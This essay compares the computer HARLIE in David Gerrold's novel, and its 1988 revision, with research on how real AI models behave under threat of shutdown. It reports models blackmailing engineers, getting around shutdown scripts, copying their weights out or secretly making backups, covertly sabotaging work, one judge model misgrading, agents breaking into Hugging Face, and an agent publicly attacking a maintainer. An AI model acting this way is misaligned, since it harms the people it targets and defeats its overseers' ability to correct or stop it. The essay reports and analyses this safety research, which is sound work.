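Eugene Spafford, a computer scientist at Purdue University, reported twice that the revised novel leaves out the VIRUS program. *A Computer Virus Primer* (Spafford, Heaphy and Ferbrache, 1989) mentions the omission in an aside. *The Internet Worm Incident* (Spafford, 1991) says the second edition has been "updated" to omit the subplot, and the quotation marks suggest that Spafford didn't consider this an improvement.

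Sean Conner, another member of the collectors' list, had read Release 2.0 and remembered it the same way. Griffiths (1999) quotes him as thinking the book was about a sentient computer in one place and had "nothing to do with viruses or worms", though Conner admitted he had read it a while ago. Eden, who also read the revised version, thought the novel had influenced the concept of computer viruses, but he could have known that from the book's reputation.

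The 1973 newspaper articles that O'Toole found suggest that this was the first time Gerrold removed the passage. May remembered an earlier cut but was not certain of it.

Spafford's summary of the 1972 subplot adds two details to the conversation Bellovin quoted. VIRUS slows a computer until it is useful only for infecting other machines. When a noisy telephone line mutates VIRUS, VACCINE stops working, so the man who wrote both programs can no longer sell a cure.

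The most likely reason for the cut is that real viruses had appeared since 1972. Spafford (1994), in *Computer Viruses as Artificial Life*, dates the first ones to about 1980, on Apple II computers. One of them, Elk Cloner, began spreading in 1981 through bulletin boards, computers that people dialled into to exchange messages and programs. In 1983 Fred Cohen, a graduate student at the University of Southern California, wrote a small self-copying program for a seminar, and his adviser suggested calling it a virus. The first significant virus for the IBM PC's operating system, Brain, appeared in January 1986. Spafford and his co-authors list five more for the IBM PC in 1987, including one that damaged hard disks at Lehigh University that November.

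These viruses mostly spread when people shared disks and programs, and they worked differently from Gerrold's. Cohen defined a virus as a program that changes other programs to include a copy of itself, while VIRUS takes over a whole computer and dials telephone numbers. The character's explanation of VIRUS was new to readers in 1972, but by 1988 a reader with a personal computer could have thought it was wrong.

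Gerrold could have corrected the explanation instead of cutting it, but he might have dropped the whole conversation anyway to tighten the book, since HARLIE doesn't use VIRUS in the plot.

On 2 November 1988, about four months after Release 2.0 came out, the Morris worm began spreading across the internet, which then connected over 60,000 computers. According to Spafford, it infected the same machines repeatedly until some were too busy to do anything else, much as VIRUS does in the first version of Gerrold's novel. Journalists looked for novelists who had predicted the worm, but the edition then in the shops no longer contained Gerrold's prediction.

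The worm also shows which parts of the 1972 passage were sound. It could run on only two families of computer, both using versions of the same operating system, so VIRUS really would have had trouble entering machines at random. But that operating system had become so common that the worm still reached thousands of machines. It read files on each machine it entered to find others that machine could connect to, rather than calling at random, and it guessed passwords from lists of common words. Spafford reports that this broke more than half of the passwords at some sites.

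### Is it a better book?

In a 2019 reply to Mullins on the American Dialect Society's mailing list, Stanton McCandlish wrote that Release 2.0 has the same overall plot but slightly tighter writing and better science. Judging by the summaries, he is right about the plot.

SF Encyclopedia agrees with Gerrold about the writing, saying that the revised version "improves the telling". The page count doesn't support his claim, since the book became slightly longer despite losing a subplot. He may have shortened individual scenes and added others. Eden still found the revised version a little tedious because it is nearly all dialogue.

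McCandlish is only partly right that the changes brought the book closer to where AI research was heading. SF Encyclopedia says Gerrold updated the technology but did not make his portrayal of AI much more sophisticated. This is plausible. Gerrold could replace an old machine with a newer one by changing a sentence, but he conveys HARLIE's mind through how it talks, so a more sophisticated HARLIE would have needed better arguments.

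Readers also disagree about how much Gerrold changed. Eden says he "substantially" rewrote the book, while Walters, referring to the background technology, calls the revision a "slight updating". Because the novel is almost entirely conversation, rewriting much of the dialogue means rewriting much of the book.

The revision matters to anyone crediting Gerrold with foresight, because the e-book on sale today contains the 1988 text. Reviewers easily forget this. Gauthier praises Gerrold for spotting a flaw in liberalism in 1972, but Gauthier found it in the 1988 text. Eden thinks the novel influenced *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, which began as a radio series in 1978. If he noticed the resemblance in a passage that Gerrold rewrote, the influence could have gone the other way.

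### A more dangerous HARLIE?

The revision probably doesn't make HARLIE much more dangerous or much more sympathetic. The blackmail is the best evidence that HARLIE became more dangerous, but only if Gerrold added it in 1988. Gauthier also describes HARLIE's "tentacles" stretching around the world to collect everything people have ever written. But in the 1972 version, HARLIE was already reprogramming other companies' computers, which is more alarming than reading their files.

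HARLIE may seem less dangerous without the VIRUS conversation. Readers of the 1972 text know what VIRUS can do, so they will worry more when they learn that HARLIE has been making telephone calls. The 1988 text leaves readers to work out the danger, although by then they could have read about computer viruses in newspapers.

The main evidence that the revision made HARLIE more sympathetic is its fear of loneliness in the revised text. Novotny doesn't mention this fear, but he says very little about any character's feelings. In Simon & Schuster's description of the reissue, HARLIE has to prove its own value, a job that falls to Auberson in Novotny's account. The story may have changed, or the publisher may have presented HARLIE as an underdog to appeal to readers.

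### HARLIE goes to war

Two years after the revision, HARLIE returned in *Voyage of the Star Wolf* (1990), the first of Gerrold's Star Wolf novels, in which Earth's navy routinely installs HARLIE units to run its warships. HARLIE also appears in a series for younger readers about three brothers who leave Earth, which SF Encyclopedia dates to 2000-2002. In the last of these books, according to the library e-book service OverDrive, the brothers travel to a distant colony with a HARLIE unit, and a malfunction in the unit "seemingly threatens" the voyage. The word "seemingly" may matter, because HARLIE's first malfunction turned out to be deliberate.

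If these books share a history with the first one, HARLIE won its fight more completely than Auberson could have hoped, because no single director can get rid of all the units once every warship carries one. It is less clear whether the first HARLIE survived. A unit built to the same design wouldn't necessarily have its memories, and it would be a separate individual, as an identical twin is.

The later books also suggest that the G.O.D. machine didn't do what Auberson promised. People still fight wars and emigrate in search of a better life, so nobody has solved all of humanity's problems. The company may never have finished the machine, or HARLIE may have finished it and then used it for its own purposes. Gerrold may also have wanted a familiar computer for his starships without worrying about what he had written in 1972. A machine that could predict everything would have made a war story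 very hard to write.

Elzer would have liked the result, because he wanted HARLIE to earn money and the navy puts one in every ship. HARLIE's friends have more reason to be uneasy, since the job makes HARLIE financially viable but doesn't clearly make it free. The navy perhaps should also have been more cautious about putting a computer with ethics but no morals in charge of a warship.

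## How does HARLIE compare with real AI systems facing shutdown?

In tests since 2025, AI models facing shutdown have pleaded with managers, blackmailed an engineer and got around shutdown commands. Researchers staged all of these situations, and later models behaved better in at least one of them. HARLIE does something harder by winning over the people who would otherwise order the shutdown.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) sets two conditions for a machine that people can reliably switch off. It must shut down when they ask, and it must not try to stop them from asking. Thorstad also wants it to do its work competently, which rules out the easy solution of a machine that does nothing. HARLIE fails only the second condition. The first is never tested in the published accounts, because Kroft and the G.O.D. machine settle the matter before anyone orders HARLIE to shut down.

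### Pleas and blackmail

In May 2025, the AI company Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 along with a system card, a report on how the model behaved in testing. In one set of tests, the model played an assistant at a fictional company and could read the company's email. The emails implied that a new AI system would soon replace the model, and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. Anthropic also instructed the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals.

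Claude Opus 4 often threatened to reveal the affair if the engineer went ahead with the replacement. It did so in 84% of runs even when the emails said that the new system was more capable and shared its values, and more often when they implied that the new system had different values. A model that cared only about its goals should have accepted a more capable successor that shared them. HARLIE doesn't accept a successor either, but it has a better reason, because no other machine can understand things for it.

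The 84% comes from a test that Anthropic designed so that the model could only blackmail the engineer or accept its replacement. When the model had other options, it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to the people in charge. HARLIE had other options too, including a loyal psychologist and a business plan, but in the 1988 text it still resorted to blackmail.

Claude Opus 4 was also much more open than HARLIE. According to Anthropic, it nearly always described its extreme actions plainly, and it was bad at doing harm subtly even when told to try. An engineer who receives a threat knows about it, but HARLIE wrote to Kroft in secret, so the directors could not respond until it was probably too late.

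*Agentic Misalignment*, a larger study that Anthropic published in June 2025, ran a similar test on 16 models from several companies. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed an executive in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. The researchers then removed the assigned goal and told each model that its replacement had the same priorities. Most models still blackmailed the executive. Some reasoned that they had served the company well, so replacing them must be a mistake. Others doubted what the emails said about the new system, or distrusted the executive because of his affair.

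These results look like self-preservation for its own sake, but the researchers couldn't tell whether they came from a wish to survive, bad reasoning about the company's interests, or suspicion of the set-up. HARLIE's motives are unclear in the same way, because it also argued that its survival was good for everyone.

### Solving math problems past the deadline

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behavior in AI, tested whether models resist being shut down. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), they asked 13 models to work through a list of math problems, using a command to fetch each new one. Partway through, a message warned that the next use of the command would run a script that shut the model down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. Thorstad reports that the three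 most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

Thorstad doesn't find this very surprising, since the researchers had told the models to finish the problems and given them no reason to think a shutdown mattered more. The later results are harder to dismiss. An instruction to allow the shutdown cut resistance to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs when told to comply even if it couldn't finish its work. Its resistance fell to 2% only when the researchers ranked the shutdown above every other instruction.

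Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, suspected that unclear instructions explained most of this. They built a close copy of the test and ran Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro through it 1,000 times. They counted a run as compliant only if the model went straight ahead with the shutdown, a stricter measure than Palisade's. Gemini complied in 7% of runs at first, and in 84% when they told it beforehand to allow a shutdown. When they explained that the shutdown took priority and how to comply, the figure rose to 100%. The same wording worked on o3 and a smaller OpenAI model, o4-mini.

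They also told each model that it would be wiped and replaced by a newer one, and the models still complied every time. In another version, the shutdown message arrived only after the model had submitted its answers, and again every model complied. A model that feared being shut down should have resisted just as much after finishing its task.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning also suggested confusion more than fear. It often raised the possibility that the shutdown message was the real puzzle to solve.

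HARLIE can't be confused in this way. It has plenty of time to find out what Elzer wants, and it understands him well. Its goal of understanding people and the world also has no natural end, so no message could arrive after it had finished. The DeepMind result is therefore less reassuring about a machine like HARLIE than about models with short tasks.

It also doesn't remove every worry about present models. Palisade's clearer instructions didn't always work, and Rajamanoharan and Nanda don't claim that theirs would work in other situations. Even if a model keeps running only because it was told to finish a task, people have still failed to shut it down.

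Thorstad accepts that Palisade found some resistance in some situations. He doubts that we can learn much from this about a future AI that is about to cause a catastrophe, because nothing in the test involved serious harm. He adds that the test used a single task and that the cases of persistent resistance came largely from one of the 13 models.

### Chimpanzees and actors

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute, makes a broader criticism. It compares research on scheming AI with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. Allen and Beatrix Gardner raised a chimpanzee called Washoe like a child, in diapers and clothes, and taught her 132 signs. Francine Patterson called herself the mother of a gorilla, Koko. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later reviewed hours of video of his own chimpanzee,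 Nim, and noticed that the trainers were unknowingly prompting many of the signs.

Like these researchers, Auberson raised his subject, loved it and judged what it could do, while no one examined the typed conversations that might have corrected him.

Summerfield and colleagues criticize studies of scheming for relying too heavily on striking anecdotes and often lacking a control, a comparison case without the suspected cause. They also think that much of the alarm comes from the menacing cover story. If researchers told a model to recommend one dessert and then told it that another was better, it might waver between the two, and nobody would call that a threat to humanity. A model that wavers between finishing its math and shutting down is in much the same position.

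Summerfield and colleagues make a similar point about blackmail. They argue that the model's behavior is weak evidence of what it would do in an ordinary office, because the researchers who tested it gave it a secret, put it under pressure and closed off the other ways to reach its goal. They compare the model to an actor who plays a gangster convincingly but is gentle at home.

This is a good reason not to conclude that Claude Opus 4 wanted to live. It is less reassuring about what the model might do, because a model that is only playing a part could still send a real threat if it had access to real email.

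It would help to have a control for HARLIE too, such as an identical HARLIE whose owners are happy to keep paying for it. It would probably still write poetry, and it might well write to Kroft, bring Auberson and Annie together and propose the G.O.D. machine, since all of these also serve its wish to understand things. If so, HARLIE would have done much of what looks like a campaign for survival even without the threat of shutdown.

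### What newer models do

Claude models no longer blackmail people in the original test. Every model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on it, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* (May 2026).

Anthropic first trained a model on examples of AIs turning down similar temptations, but this reduced misbehavior only from 22% to 15%. When the company rewrote the examples so that the AI also thought through its values, the figure fell to 3%. Training on conversations in which the AI advises a user facing an ethical dilemma worked just as well and needed far less text, even though those conversations were nothing like the test.

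The perfect score may make the models look somewhat safer than they are, because a model can recognize a famous test. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) mentions an experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is slightly older than Haiku 4.5. The model normally blackmailed nobody, but when researchers suppressed its internal signs of recognizing a test, it resorted to blackmail in about 7% of runs. That is still far below 96%, so most of the improvement seems to be real. Anthropic says its methods can't yet rule out a model choosing to take catastrophic action on its own.

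Lynch and colleagues also put models from six companies through new simulations, one of which included a shutdown. Gemini 3.1 Pro had instructions to comply gracefully, but it saved a copy of its memory in public and invited people to keep their own copies. When the operator told it to take the copy down, it removed the visible invitation and secretly made another backup. This fails Thorstad's first condition and goes further than HARLIE, which isn't known to have copied itself anywhere.

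The report doesn't give a frequency for this case, but a related simulation does. In the simulation, models worked on a research project that they had reason to object to, and their managers had told them to drop the objection. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the work in 11 of 20 runs. Kimi K2.6 acted in secret once, and the other ten models never did. Many of those ten interfered without permission but told the team what they had done.

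On this evidence, most models from the first half of 2026 are less secretive than HARLIE, though not always more obedient. The evidence for any single model is thin, since a model that showed no secret sabotage in 20 runs could still do it as much as 16% of the time. The researchers also looked for failures and adjusted the scenarios as they went, mostly using a few models, so they warn against using the figures to rank companies. AI companies have since released more capable models.

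In one incident outside the laboratory, an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks with little supervision) submitted code to a widely used software project, and a volunteer maintainer rejected it. The agent then published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind. Only its code was at stake, not its existence. HARLIE's blackmail works the same way, by making refusal harmful to the person deciding.

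### Winning over the overseer

No model in these tests had months to befriend the person judging it. Research on persuasion is closer to what happens between HARLIE and Auberson, partly because it also uses typed conversation.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with almost 19,000 conversations. In the first, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI or a human for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who helped choose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI still shifted opinion 4.6 points further than the elite debaters did. Among people who initially opposed the policy, 48% of those who talked to the AI ended up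 supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to humans, depending on the group of persuaders.

In another experiment, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real money for the charity Save the Children.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can say. The debaters took a minute and a half to write a reply of about 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly human length and speed, and coached the debaters on the AI that had beaten them, the two sides tied.

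HARLIE would fall somewhere in between. A teletypewriter that printed ten characters a second could produce about 160 words in the time a debater needed for 54. The company's fast printers let HARLIE produce far more text, and it filled 180,000 feet of paper with detail about the G.O.D. machine. The persuasion results suggest that this was a reasonable way to sell the machine, provided that somebody read at least part of the output.

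It is less clear whether HARLIE gained much from knowing Auberson so well. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes one study that found AI messages worked significantly better when they matched the reader's psychological profile, and a larger one that found tailoring had only small effects and facts mattered more. But these studies used only messages and short conversations, while HARLIE became Auberson's friend and helped him find a lover.

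The closest parallel to HARLIE's relationship with Auberson comes from another simulation by Lynch and colleagues. Claude Opus 4.5 worked as an assistant at a fictional version of Anthropic and came to believe that the company was misreporting a safety result. Its managers told it to drop the matter, and it had no way to contact outsiders itself. It gave the evidence to a nervous junior employee, kept reminding her what was at stake, and helped her word a message to researchers at other companies, which she sent.

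As with Auberson and HARLIE, a human ended up speaking for Claude Opus 4.5 because it couldn't speak for itself. But Claude warned her that she was risking her job, and its own survival wasn't the issue. HARLIE, by contrast, let Auberson make promises to the board without telling him who would benefit most from the machine.

A machine can also win over its overseer without having a plan. Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, had the job of checking whether the company's LaMDA system produced hateful or discriminatory language. In June 2022 he said publicly that it was sentient. He published conversations in which LaMDA's replies described a deep fear of being turned off and likened this to death. He also invited a lawyer to talk to it. Google said its experts had reviewed his claims and found no support for them. The company put him on leave and dismissed him in July.

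Lemoine went from evaluator to advocate, as Auberson did. However, nobody was threatening to switch LaMDA off, and it mentioned a fear of being switched off only after Lemoine asked what it was afraid of. LaMDA had learned from an enormous amount of human writing, in which death is about the most predictable answer to that question. Earlier in the conversation, Lemoine had also told it that he assumed it wanted more people at Google to know it was sentient. He was leading LaMDA toward its answers, and Nim's trainers made the same kind of mistake.

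An AI overseer can also take sides, even though it can't fall in love or worry about its career. Lynch and colleagues asked models to mark whether another AI had followed its instructions. In every case the other AI had refused on ethical grounds, so the correct mark was "non-compliant". When the researchers said that this mark would help train future models not to refuse in such cases, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong mark in 86% of its answers. The figure fell to 17% when they reversed the stated consequence, although the cases were the same.

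Giving the judge a formal way to decline sharply reduced Mythos Preview's wrong marks, to 4%. Models from other companies gave far fewer wrong marks in the main experiment, but the researchers had chosen cases that Claude models tend to care about.

### HARLIE's telephone and the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking skills. HARLIE does something similar by telephone, on a much smaller scale. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

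METR found that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked. Nobody had threatened to switch them off, and METR didn't attribute the attack to a wish to survive. This makes the incident a poor match for HARLIE's story, where HARLIE uses outside access in its effort to avoid being shut down. The incident is also more worrying in one respect, because Dorne and Elzer could have avoided provoking HARLIE by leaving it alone, whereas an agent that breaks into other companies to do better on a test does so without being threatened.

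HARLIE's other advantage over the agents was one influential friend, a shareholder. The agents had hundreds of colleagues, but METR did not report that any of them was a shareholder.

Real models can also copy themselves more easily than HARLIE could, because a trained model is a set of files, mostly numbers called weights. In a few extreme scenarios, Anthropic saw Claude Opus 4 send copies of its weights to an outside server, usually when the model believed the company was about to retrain it for something plainly harmful. The model was much more likely to continue an escape if it was told that one had already succeeded. All the servers and escapes were fictional, and Anthropic thought its security would have stopped a real attempt.

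### What Anthropic promises its old models

In November 2025 Anthropic addressed the question that HARLIE's board faced. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. Before retiring a model, Anthropic will also interview it about its development and use, and record any preferences it has about future models, though the company doesn't promise to act on them.

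Anthropic gave four reasons. Some users grow attached to a model, and researchers may want to study old ones. Models may also have interests that matter morally, though the company called this speculative. The fourth was safety, since tests like the one on Claude Opus 4 had shown that the prospect of replacement could lead a model to misbehave.

Under this policy, a company can stop paying to run a model and still keep it intact, whereas Elzer's plan was to shut HARLIE down and sell the components. Keeping a model intact is much cheaper for Anthropic than it would have been for HARLIE's owners, because stored weights take up some disk space, while HARLIE's components were worth enough that Elzer wanted the money.

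The interview would also have been useful to the board. In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was broadly neutral about its retirement. Its responses included requests that Anthropic standardize the interviews and give more support to users attached to a particular model. HARLIE would surely have had stronger views, and the directors would at least have heard them from HARLIE instead of from Auberson. They would still have had to remember that HARLIE was trying to influence the result.

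Anthropic's promise to store old models might not have satisfied HARLIE. Storage would reassure a machine that only feared destruction, but HARLIE wants to understand things, which it can't do while stored. The promise also lasts only as long as the company. If Anthropic went bankrupt, its creditors might see old models much as Elzer sees HARLIE.

### Did Gerrold see this coming?

Gerrold imagined a computer that resists shutdown by persuasion and, at least by 1988, by blackmail. Claude Opus 4 used both in 2025. The similarity is weaker evidence of foresight than it looks, because today's models learn from enormous collections of text that include science fiction and much discussion of it, and may include Gerrold's novel.

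The test resembles a novel partly because the researchers, who have also read science fiction, wrote it to produce a dramatic choice. They decided that the model should face replacement, and they supplied the affair. HARLIE and the models also have a common source in human behavior. People pleaded and blackmailed long before Gerrold wrote about it, and Summerfield and colleagues point out that models could pick up such schemes from ordinary writing about people.

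The best evidence about the effect of AI stories comes from Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained four fairly small language models from scratch, varying only what the training text contained about AI. One model had the ordinary mix. Another had that mix with most discussion of AI filtered out, including fictional evil computers such as HAL 9000. The other two had the ordinary mix plus about 1% of invented documents, including news articles, science fiction passages and film plots. The AIs behaved badly in one model's invented documents and well in the other's.

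Each model then answered thousands of questions about what an AI should do in a difficult situation, such as a threatened shutdown, by choosing between a good action and a bad one that would have helped it pursue its goals. The invented documents covered situations like those in only some of the questions.

| Training text | Bad choices, situations covered by the documents | Bad choices, other situations |
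|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mix | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

What people write about AI clearly affected the models. Removing it from the training data reduced bad choices by 14 percentage points in the first group and 18 in the second. But many bad choices remained, so stories about rebellious computers can't be the whole explanation. A model picking at random would make the bad choice half the time, so the models trained on the ordinary mix and on stories of bad AIs may often have been close to guessing.

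The extra bad stories did only a little harm, and it didn't last. After Tice and colleagues gave all four models the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant, the one trained on extra bad examples made fewer bad choices than the one trained on the ordinary mix. The good examples still helped after this training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on them chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on the ordinary mix. These were multiple-choice answers from small models, so they don't show that a large model blackmailed an engineer because of something it had read.

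An early version of Claude Opus 4 sometimes took on the character of a deceptive AI from Anthropic's own research, and Anthropic thought it had probably learned the role from published transcripts in its training data. The company later traced the blackmail mainly to what models learn in the first stage of training, before they are taught to be assistants. Anthropic also found that training one model on documents about the principles it wants Claude to follow, together with stories about admirable AIs, cut that model's blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. It isn't clear how much of the drop came from the stories.

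None of these studies singled out HARLIE, and one novel is a tiny part of a model's training data. The novel would make an odd addition to Anthropic's collection, because although HARLIE is curious, funny and fond of its friends, it also misleads them and gets everything it wants.
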